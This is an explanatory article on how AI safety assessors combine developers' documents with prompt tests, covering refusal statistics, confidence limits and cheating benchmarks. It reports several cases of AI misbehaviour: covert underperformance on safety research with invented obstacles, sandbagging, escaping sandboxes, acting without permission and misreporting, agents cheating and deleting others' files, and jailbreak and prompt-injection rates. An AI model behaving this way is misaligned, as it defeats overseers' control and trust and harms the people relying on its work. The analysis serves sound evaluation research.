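# Combining developers' documents with prompt tests in AI safety assessment

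## What is being assessed, and with what evidence

An AI safety assessment is a judgement about how much harm an AI model could do, or about how responsibly its developer handles that risk. Government institutes, nonprofits and university researchers make these assessments. They use two kinds of evidence, what the developer publishes about the model and how the model responds to test prompts.

Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model from the US company Anthropic, provides an example of both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes the claim that 97.98% of its responses to harmful requests did not facilitate the harm. The requests covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic sent them one message at a time, without a system prompt, the standing instructions that usually precede a user's message.

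In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested the model from outside, using 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests. The prompts were limited to self-harm, violence and other harmful content, and bias, and a safe model should refuse all of them. Opus 4.8, again without a system prompt, refused 94 and complied with 3.

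That is a refusal rate of about 97%, so the two results agree about as closely as 97 prompts allow (one changed answer moves the outside figure by about a percentage point). They are still different measurements, because Anthropic chose its own prompts and had another Claude model grade the answers for harmfulness, while Moshood and colleagues had three automated classifiers vote on whether each answer was a refusal.

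Documentation-based evidence is what a developer states about a model or about the developer's own practices. A behavioural test gives the model prompts or tasks and grades what it does. Moshood and colleagues call a claim prompt-testable if someone can write prompts whose responses bear on whether it is true. For example, prompts can test a claim that a model refuses to help with violence, but not a claim about how the company filtered its training data, since no answer from the model would settle it.

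### The documents

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks, limits and safeguards. The one for Opus 4.8 runs to more than 240 pages and covers topics from cyberattacks to political bias. Anthropic distinguishes it from a Risk Report, which covers all the company's models and analyses the overall risk with every safeguard in place. The system card covers one new model and how it changes that overall risk. Readers need both documents to see the company's full argument that its models are safe enough.

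A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic has two, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a compliance framework that sets out how it meets legal obligations in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the compliance framework's two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but still depends on people for large operations. A model in the upper tier runs whole operations alone and develops new offensive techniques. The tier helps determine which protections Anthropic must build before a broad release.

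Developers also publish behaviour specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave and what values it should act on. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. A specification states what the developer intends, so a model can fall short of it without anyone having reported a false result. Anthropic itself checks how well its models follow the constitution, and judged in the Opus 4.8 card that the model adheres to it well.

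Some practices aren't described in any public document, so assessors have to ask about them. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute sent out 35 questions for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades and compares nine AI companies. The questions covered matters such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing and the use of unreleased models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The Institute had only public material for the other four.

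### Practices, model and product

A verdict can be about the developer's practices, such as its testing before release or its protection of whistleblowers. It can also be about the model, which is the trained network, or about the deployed product, which is the model together with its system prompt, filters and access rules. "Claude is safe" could mean any of these, and evidence for one meaning may provide little support for the others.

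Filters can make a product far less capable than the model underneath it. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real open-source software and must reproduce the flaw. Opus 4.8 succeeded on the first try in 78.8% of the tasks with its safeguards off, and in 1.0% with them on. The higher figure is relevant to an assessor who worries that someone might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The lower figure describes what a customer gets by asking plainly. CyberGym does not measure how much more a customer might get by trying to fool the filters.

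A system prompt alone can also matter. When Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately throughout in 58% of them as a bare model and 78% on claude.ai, the company's own chat service, where the default system prompt applies. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 12 points respectively, though Anthropic calls the improvement significant. Other companies' apps built on Opus 4.8 don't include that prompt by default, though Anthropic encourages developers to write similar instructions. The claude.ai figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves in those apps.

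Inferring what a model can do from how a product behaves can also go wrong. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. When Fable's filters flag a request, most interfaces pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The filters fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so somebody who ran those tests on Fable 5.1 would mostly be grading Opus 4.8, and the error would be large. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, or 98%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

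Such arrangements change from version to version, so a test result for "Fable" means little without a version number. Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

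Evidence about one product sometimes applies to another, but someone has to explain why. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment of Mythos 5 had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, in which it includes deception and cooperation with misuse. It inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference seems reasonable for deception, since filters for biology and cybersecurity have no obvious bearing on whether a model deceives its user about ordinary work. It is much weaker for misuse in those two fields, because the filters are what distinguish the two products.

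A developer's practices can also differ from what its model's behavior suggests, as Alibaba Cloud illustrates. The company has no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D- for safety frameworks and an F for risk assessment. Yet the Institute also credits it with stronger-than-expected results on safety benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because benchmarks measure how the current model answers a fixed set of prompts, not what the company would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous. The lack of a published framework also does not prove that the company lacks safety practices, since the Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

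### Test results that the developer reports

The 97.98% figure for Opus 4.8 came from a behavioural test, but the public reads it in a company's document. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in both of these system cards in-house. For an outside assessor, such a figure is documentation about behaviour, because the assessor has not seen the model do anything and has only the developer's account of what it did.

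That account depends on choices that readers cannot redo. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced the model that grades the answers. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, while the new one gives more middling scores, so moderate violations that might once have passed as harmless now count. Scores for earlier Claude models may therefore differ slightly from those in earlier cards, even though the models had not changed. Readers know about the new grader because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic also notes that its figures for harmful requests describe the model without the filters it adds in deployment, and that the claude.ai results used a near-final version of the system prompt. The 99.17% that it reports for harmful requests on claude.ai therefore does not exactly measure the service that customers went on to use.

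The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes.

Developer-reported results have a clear advantage because developers have more access to the model. They can switch off its safeguards or test a "helpful-only" version that never had any. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have obtained the 78.8% on CyberGym. Requests sent through ordinary accounts may also pass through live filters, so a researcher may be testing the product, filters included, rather than the model alone.

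A test that an outside organisation runs but the developer arranges and publishes falls between developers' documents and prompt tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.1 before release with access granted by Anthropic, which published METR's conclusions in the system card. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it had drawn on one source of information it could not disclose.

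When assessing any such result, it helps to know who chose the prompts, ran them, graded the answers and decided to publish. Anthropic did all four for the 97.98% result. The researchers in Oregon did all four for the result of 94 refusals out of 97, taking their prompts from a public benchmark, and have released their code and data so that others can repeat the work.

### Indicators and verdicts

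Most assessments score several items, called indicators. An indicator can be a question, such as whether the company lets outsiders test its models before release, or a score on a safety benchmark. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the indicator scores into one overall score or a verdict, which is the conclusion the assessor announces. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six domains. Expert reviewers give each company a letter grade in each domain, and the Institute averages the grades. Four of the indicators are sets of benchmark results for the companies' flagship models, while most of the others concern policies and conduct, so a company's overall grade is partly a grade for its model.

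Verdicts come in several forms. A ranking puts developers or models in order, while a grade measures each one against a standard. In the summer 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic ranks first but gets only a C+, a mediocre grade that the ranking alone would not show. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all get an F, so readers need their scores (0.65, 0.47 and 0.33) or their ranks (seventh, eighth and ninth) to tell them apart.

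A pass or fail decision compares one case with one threshold, regardless of how other companies' models perform. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower one, because it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed the upper one, which concerns new weapons and the rare experts needed to develop them. These decisions depend heavily on the wording of the threshold, which a developer can change if it sets its own. Before the Opus 4.8 release, Anthropic changed the upper threshold. A model previously crossed it by significantly helping people make weapons far worse than past catastrophes, and now must functionally substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic regards this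 as a clarification and believes its earlier conclusions would stand under either wording, but on a plain reading the new threshold is harder to cross, since substituting for an expert is harder than helping one.

### Which assessments use which evidence

Some assessors look only at what developers publish or disclose. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose. Other assessors only test the models. Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench benchmarks score models' responses, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tasks and counted how often models took a prohibited or out-of-scope action to finish them. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried this at least some of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of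 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

Assessors combine documents and tests in different ways. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, in its *AI Verify Testing Framework*, asks companies to back a checklist of responsible practices with documents, and complements the checklist with technical testing tools. Moshood and colleagues use developers' documents to decide what to test.

| Assessment | Evidence | What it judges |
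| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI ratings | Documents only | Companies' published safety frameworks |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Documents only | How much developers disclose |
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | Tests only | Models' responses to benchmark prompts |
| UK AI Security Institute's cheating tests, via Axios | Tests only | Models' rule-breaking in cybersecurity tasks |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Both | Companies, including their models' benchmark scores |
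| AI Verify, AI Verify Foundation | Both | An organisation's practices and its AI system |
| Claim-based testing, Moshood and colleagues | Both | Whether a model's behaviour contradicts its system card |

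## What a developer's documents can show

A developer's documents mix promises, accounts of how the company works, test results and descriptions of how a model should behave. Disproving each of these requires a different kind of evidence.

### Four kinds of statement

A commitment is a promise about what the company will do, often under a condition, such as pausing development if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The company breaks such a promise if the condition is met and it carries on anyway. Many commitments are too loose to be broken. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as large as a pause. A company that promises only to consider pausing can keep its word without ever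 pausing. Companies can also reword a commitment, as Anthropic did with its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments, and point out that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation without a change log and stated reasons.

A description of process covers what the company does now. For example, OpenAI describes how its teams handle alerts from the system that monitors its models during training. If a team cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects it to pause the activity. Disproving this description would require a record of the alerts and of what the teams did next. Part of such a record is public. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a research model got around its network restrictions during training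 on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Whether that broke the 30-minute rule depends on whether the rule already applied to that run and when the clock started, which only OpenAI's own records would show.

A reported number can be wrong, but critics usually accept it and dispute what it means. Anthropic's 97.98% could be correct for the prompts it chose and still be a poor guide to results on requests that people phrase differently.

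A specification of intended behaviour is harder to falsify, because a model can depart from it without making it false. It would be false if the developer were aiming at something else, and seriously misleading if the training rewarded the opposite of the behaviour it describes. Test prompts can show whether a model follows a specification, and can be used to check many reported results, but they rarely provide evidence about commitments or processes.

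### What outsiders can learn only from the developer

Nobody outside a company can prompt a model that the company never releases. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. Mint, following a Wall Street Journal report, says the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

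Something similar happened earlier in the year with a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring before restoring access for some staff. Knowing that the existing evaluations missed these failures helps readers interpret the results of those evaluations for other models.

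According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Developers' documents can also show the decisions that follow from the tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's judgement that both GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, while only Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Outsiders can measure how well Astra breaks into a test network, but they cannot find out by prompting it where OpenAI draws the line between High and Critical, or which safeguards a model needs once it crosses it.

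A prompt also cannot reveal who has the authority to stop a release. A safety framework could state this, but most of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues read do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to document such a position in detail.

### OpenAI's report on covert underperformance

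On 4 November 2026 OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", a report that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI describes the model abandoning working solutions, adding unnecessary prerequisites, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, dates the first sighting of this behaviour to 20 August. One researcher who was using Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model.

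To check the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI then graded Astra's work against a checklist the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

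Open refusals explain little of this gap. IT之家 reports that it was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also excluded runs in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the most likely explanation, but can't rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

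The report also covers training, which tests of the finished model could not have reconstructed. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. In certain tests, one of the graders that produced those scores rated quiet withholding above both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI says a model with objections should refuse openly, so this grader was rewarding the opposite of what the company wanted. OpenAI has not established that the grader caused the problem.

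Outside prompt tests would probably have missed all this, because refusal tests count refusals and Astra appeared to be helping. Even under the capabilities framing it completed only 16% of the items, so a poor result on any single task would have looked like an ordinary failure on a hard task. In staff's everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. At that rate, a set of 97 requests (the number that Moshood and colleagues used to test refusals) would have about a one in five chance of including any such case, and the tester would need to see the model's reasoning to recognise it. OpenAI's own monitors failed to flag most of the sessions that had made its researchers suspicious.

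Mowshowitz relates that keltan, an outside user who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, complained in September that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into videos for the institute but not into videos for a youth arts charity. This fits OpenAI's finding, but it is one person's impression of two quite different jobs, and without matched tasks there was no good way to tell bias from chance. OpenAI had matched tasks, but the public learned the result only eleven weeks after the problem was first noticed.

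### How assessors score documents

The study by Stelling and colleagues is among the most detailed attempts to score developers' documents. The researchers, all at SaferAI when they did the work, scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. They took the criteria from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the largest risk a company is willing to accept.

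These are low marks against a demanding standard, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may be natural in such a young field. So they also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance (20% against 75%), perhaps because a company can copy an audit committee from banking, while some methods for analysing risks from advanced AI don't exist yet.

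Other assessors score how completely a developer documents a model. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, automated the job. Their software searches public sources for what a developer has disclosed on each topic, and three language models independently label the coverage as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label determines the score. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3. The topics fall into eight sections with these weights:

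| Section | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risk | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Model data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

Safety evaluation and critical risk together make up 45% of the total, as Mamirov and colleagues intended. The weights within the sections are odder. A description of the training dataset earns 7 points, more than any other item. The results of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, earn 1 point, the same as naming the organisation that built the model.

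Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, and much of that material was superficial.

The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index reports a general decline in transparency (Stanford University, 2025). Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to sixth, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

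The two transparency scores can differ sharply. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leading developers, at about 80%, while Stanford's index for the same year puts it in the bottom half. The methods are quite different. Mamirov and colleagues use only public information, and they say the 2024 edition of Stanford's index used data that developers supplied. Neither score measures the quality of xAI's safety work, which the Future of Life Institute was trying to judge when it gave the company an F.

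In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in AI development, graded five companies on their readiness for a model that tries to escape human control. It looked for a containment plan, written in advance, that sets out whose access the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), Guidelight judged only public material against six practices from its own standard. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, because it had repeatedly halted work after incidents and had described what must happen before work restarts, although Guidelight found no formal plan for future cases. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

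Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, links OpenAI's improved grade to what the company published after one of those incidents. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to get around a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then disclosed more about how it isolates misbehaving models.

### What silence means

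The companies' replies to Guidelight show how hard it is to interpret a missing document. Inc. Russia reports that Google objected that the grades did not reflect all its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. OpenAI said it has a process for restricting a model or taking it offline completely, and that it has used this process. The grades, as Assodigitale notes, measure only what outsiders can verify, so any of the three might have good internal procedures.

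A careful company may have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Lily Li, a lawyer who spoke about the Guidelight findings, said that a company that breaks a very specific public promise may face claims of false advertising. Mamirov and colleagues add that good documentation takes dedicated staff and can reveal trade secrets. A company may also reject the assessor's questions. Mistral was one of the four companies that did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, it said that the Institute's framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify. This objection is about the grading and does not show what Mistral does to manage risk.

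A developer's silence about a practice is still evidence that the practice is missing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how readily developers with good practices publish them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 50 of 100 developers have a containment plan and that 60% of those 50 publish it. That leaves 20 developers with an unpublished plan and 50 with none, so the chance that a silent developer has a plan is 20 in 70, or 29%. If legal worries are so strong that only 10% publish, 45 developers have an unpublished plan, and the chance is 45 in 95, or 47%. In the second case the assessor learns almost nothing from silence, because the chance was 50% to begin with.

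A company's silence is therefore more informative if it otherwise publishes freely. Anthropic publishes very long system cards, so a general reluctance to publish is a poor explanation for its low grade from Guidelight. An assessor can also ask a company directly whether it has a plan. A refusal to answer is more informative than a failure to publish, which may be an oversight, although lawyers may have made the decision to refuse.

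Disclosure laws rule out some innocent explanations for a missing document. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules. A developer that doesn't publish a required document is either breaking the law or claiming that the law doesn't apply to it.

### Whether disclosure deserves credit in itself

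Some assessments give a company credit for disclosing something, whatever the disclosure contains. The best reason to do so is that outsiders can then check what the company disclosed. For example, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges a test that is one of OpenAI's main pieces of evidence that GPT-6 Astra is well aligned. OpenAI planted a second answer to hard hacking problems in the software that ran the test, where a model could find it by cheating. The post questions how much good behaviour there can prove if Astra could tell it was being tested. Whether or not that criticism is right, nobody could have made it if OpenAI had published only its conclusion.

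Credit for disclosure also affects what companies choose to look for. Suppose an assessor marks down OpenAI for Astra's 6-point gap but not a competitor that has never run such a test. The competitor then gets a better rating because it didn't test, and OpenAI has a reason not to publish next time.

An objection to scoring documents is that it rewards good writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have documented, and that their scores reflect the presence of commitments rather than their quality. A company that copied the best passages from its competitors' frameworks could reach the study's peer ceiling of about 54%, three times the median, before changing anything except its own framework. Automated scoring of completeness has the same weakness, because checking whether a card discusses deception doesn't establish whether the discussion is true.

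This objection is serious, but it has less force where a written promise has consequences. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine also gives lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". An assessor who wants to reward disclosure rather than careful wording should therefore credit statements specific enough to be proved false. OpenAI's underperformance report qualifies because anyone with access to Astra can write matched tasks and see whether the gap appears, while a promise to consider pausing "as appropriate" is too vague to test.

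## What prompt tests can show

In a behavioural test, the tester chooses a hazard, writes prompts, fixes the setting, samples the model's responses, grades them and works out how often the model failed. Two competent testers can choose differently at every step and report quite different failure rates for the same model.

### From a hazard to a rate

A hazard can concern what a model can do or what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call these capabilities and propensities in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. CyberGym tests a capability because it counts the software flaws a model can reproduce. A refusal test such as SORRY-Bench tests a propensity, since a model may know how to do what it declines to do.

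The tester then writes or borrows prompts for that hazard. Some should be harmless, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The tester also has to decide whether to publish the prompts. Anyone can repeat a test with public prompts, but those prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then handle them better than it handles new requests. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan keeps private the prompts behind *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of safety tests. However, this means outsiders can't judge whether the prompts are any good.

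The setting includes the system prompt, the filters and any tools the model can use. The right setting depends on whether the tester is judging the model or the deployed product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to know what a malicious user could do with a model, so it runs cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one response per prompt may mislead. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) collected seven responses to each version of each prompt, one with the model's randomness turned off and six with it on. Another model sorted the responses into refusals, harmful compliance, off-topic answers, and responses that merely continued the text of the prompt.

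Finally, the failure rate depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester runs each of 20 prompts seven times, and the model gives one harmful response to each prompt. The failure rate is 14% if the tester counts responses and 100% if the tester counts prompts. The 14% better estimates how often people who ask once will get a harmful answer, while the 100% is closer to the success rate of an attacker willing to ask seven times.

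### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model refuses all of 97 harmful prompts, three more than Opus 4.8 refused. Its true failure rate on such prompts could still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent draws from a larger pool, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 97 times:

(1 − p)^97

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 3.04%. So a model that fails on about 3% of similar prompts would still pass every prompt in the test one time in twenty, and the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a good approximation of this limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

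For Opus 4.8, with its 3 failures, the same reasoning puts the upper limit at about 7.8%.

These limits apply only to prompts like the ones in the test, and only if each prompt adds new information, which is often not the case. Burnat and Davidson collected 840 responses from OLMo-3-Instruct, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, using only 20 underlying requests. Of the 48 harmful responses, 29 came from a single request. Without that request, the harmful rate would have been 2.4% instead of 5.7%. For most purposes the sample size is 20, and anyone who used 840 in the formula would be far too confident in the result.

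### Why repeated attempts matter

A persistent attacker can have a high chance of success even when each attempt has a low one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^100).

Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A 5% average might mean that 5% of prompts always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one of the failing prompts 100 times would then never succeed, although one who tries 100 different prompts would still have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Attackers can also reuse what worked in an earlier attempt, which may raise their next chance of success well above 5%.

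FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured this kind of reuse in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at roughly $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at roughly $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

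The 97-prompt calculation can be applied to the 1,000 random attacks. Since none succeeded, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same way would be universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Sol. The calculation doesn't work for the 500 expert-guided attacks, because the experts didn't sample at random, and it sets no limit for techniques outside FAR.AI's collection of publicly documented ones. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor.

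### Two current test-only assessments

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The leaderboard lists 56 models. Each model gets harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless requests about the same subjects, which it should answer. The score averages the two success rates, giving more weight to refusing harmful requests.

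Harmless requests lower the score of a model that refuses everything. Suppose a hypothetical test gives harmful requests two thirds of the weight and harmless ones one third. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the harmful requests and 0% on the harmless ones, for a weighted average of 67. A model that gets 90% on both scores 90. With only the harmful requests, the first model would score 100 and the second 90.

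Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. That makes the answers easier to grade, but a high score is not evidence of how a model handles the harms left out. The company also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without safety classifiers. Running open models this way is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, who could do the same, but it is less useful to a business that plans to add its own filters.

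Gray Swan's tracker is broader, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. It publishes a separate result for each benchmark, and not all the results use the same unit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the figures for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

| Hazard | What the rate means | Results |
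| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with chemical weapons | Chance of a break within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Help with biological weapons | Chance of a break within one attempt | Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Chance of a break across 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | Share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

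The 5.7% for one attempt is not comparable with the 94.3% for 15. If attempts were independent, a 5.7% chance per attempt would give about 59% over 15 attempts, and 94.3% over 15 would correspond to about 17% per attempt.

The cheating test runs models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of just answering. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

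An average over scenarios doesn't show which scenarios had cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean a little cheating in every scenario, or cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. The difference would matter a lot to a company whose work resembles that one scenario. And 0.8% isn't negligible for a busy agent. Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is very close to zero because agents "meet chances like these many times a day", as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8%, an agent that meets 1,000 such chances will cheat about eight times on average, whether or not the occasions are independent.

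The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published another test of cheating, CheatBench, in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, against 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Opus 5.5 was the most honest model on CheatBench, with Muse Spark 1.3 next at 39%, but four OpenAI models ranked ahead of it on Gray Swan's test. Both rates could be right, because the two organisations chose different tasks and Opus 5.5 has no single rate of cheating. Grok models cheated a great deal on both tests, so that conclusion is safer than either percentage for Opus 5.5.

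### Hazards and failures that a test misses

Prompts can easily miss the hazard they were meant to cover. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that a general reasoning benchmark might not reveal whether a model can produce dangerous biological information. Testing for that danger requires a benchmark built for it, with biologists involved. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and notes that many cover only very specific aspects of safety, and many contain model-written questions, which can be unreliable.

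Even a well-built set of prompts tests only for problems its writers thought of. Vanschoren warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may get around them, and recommends adding red teaming and monitoring after release. GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research was an unforeseen harm.

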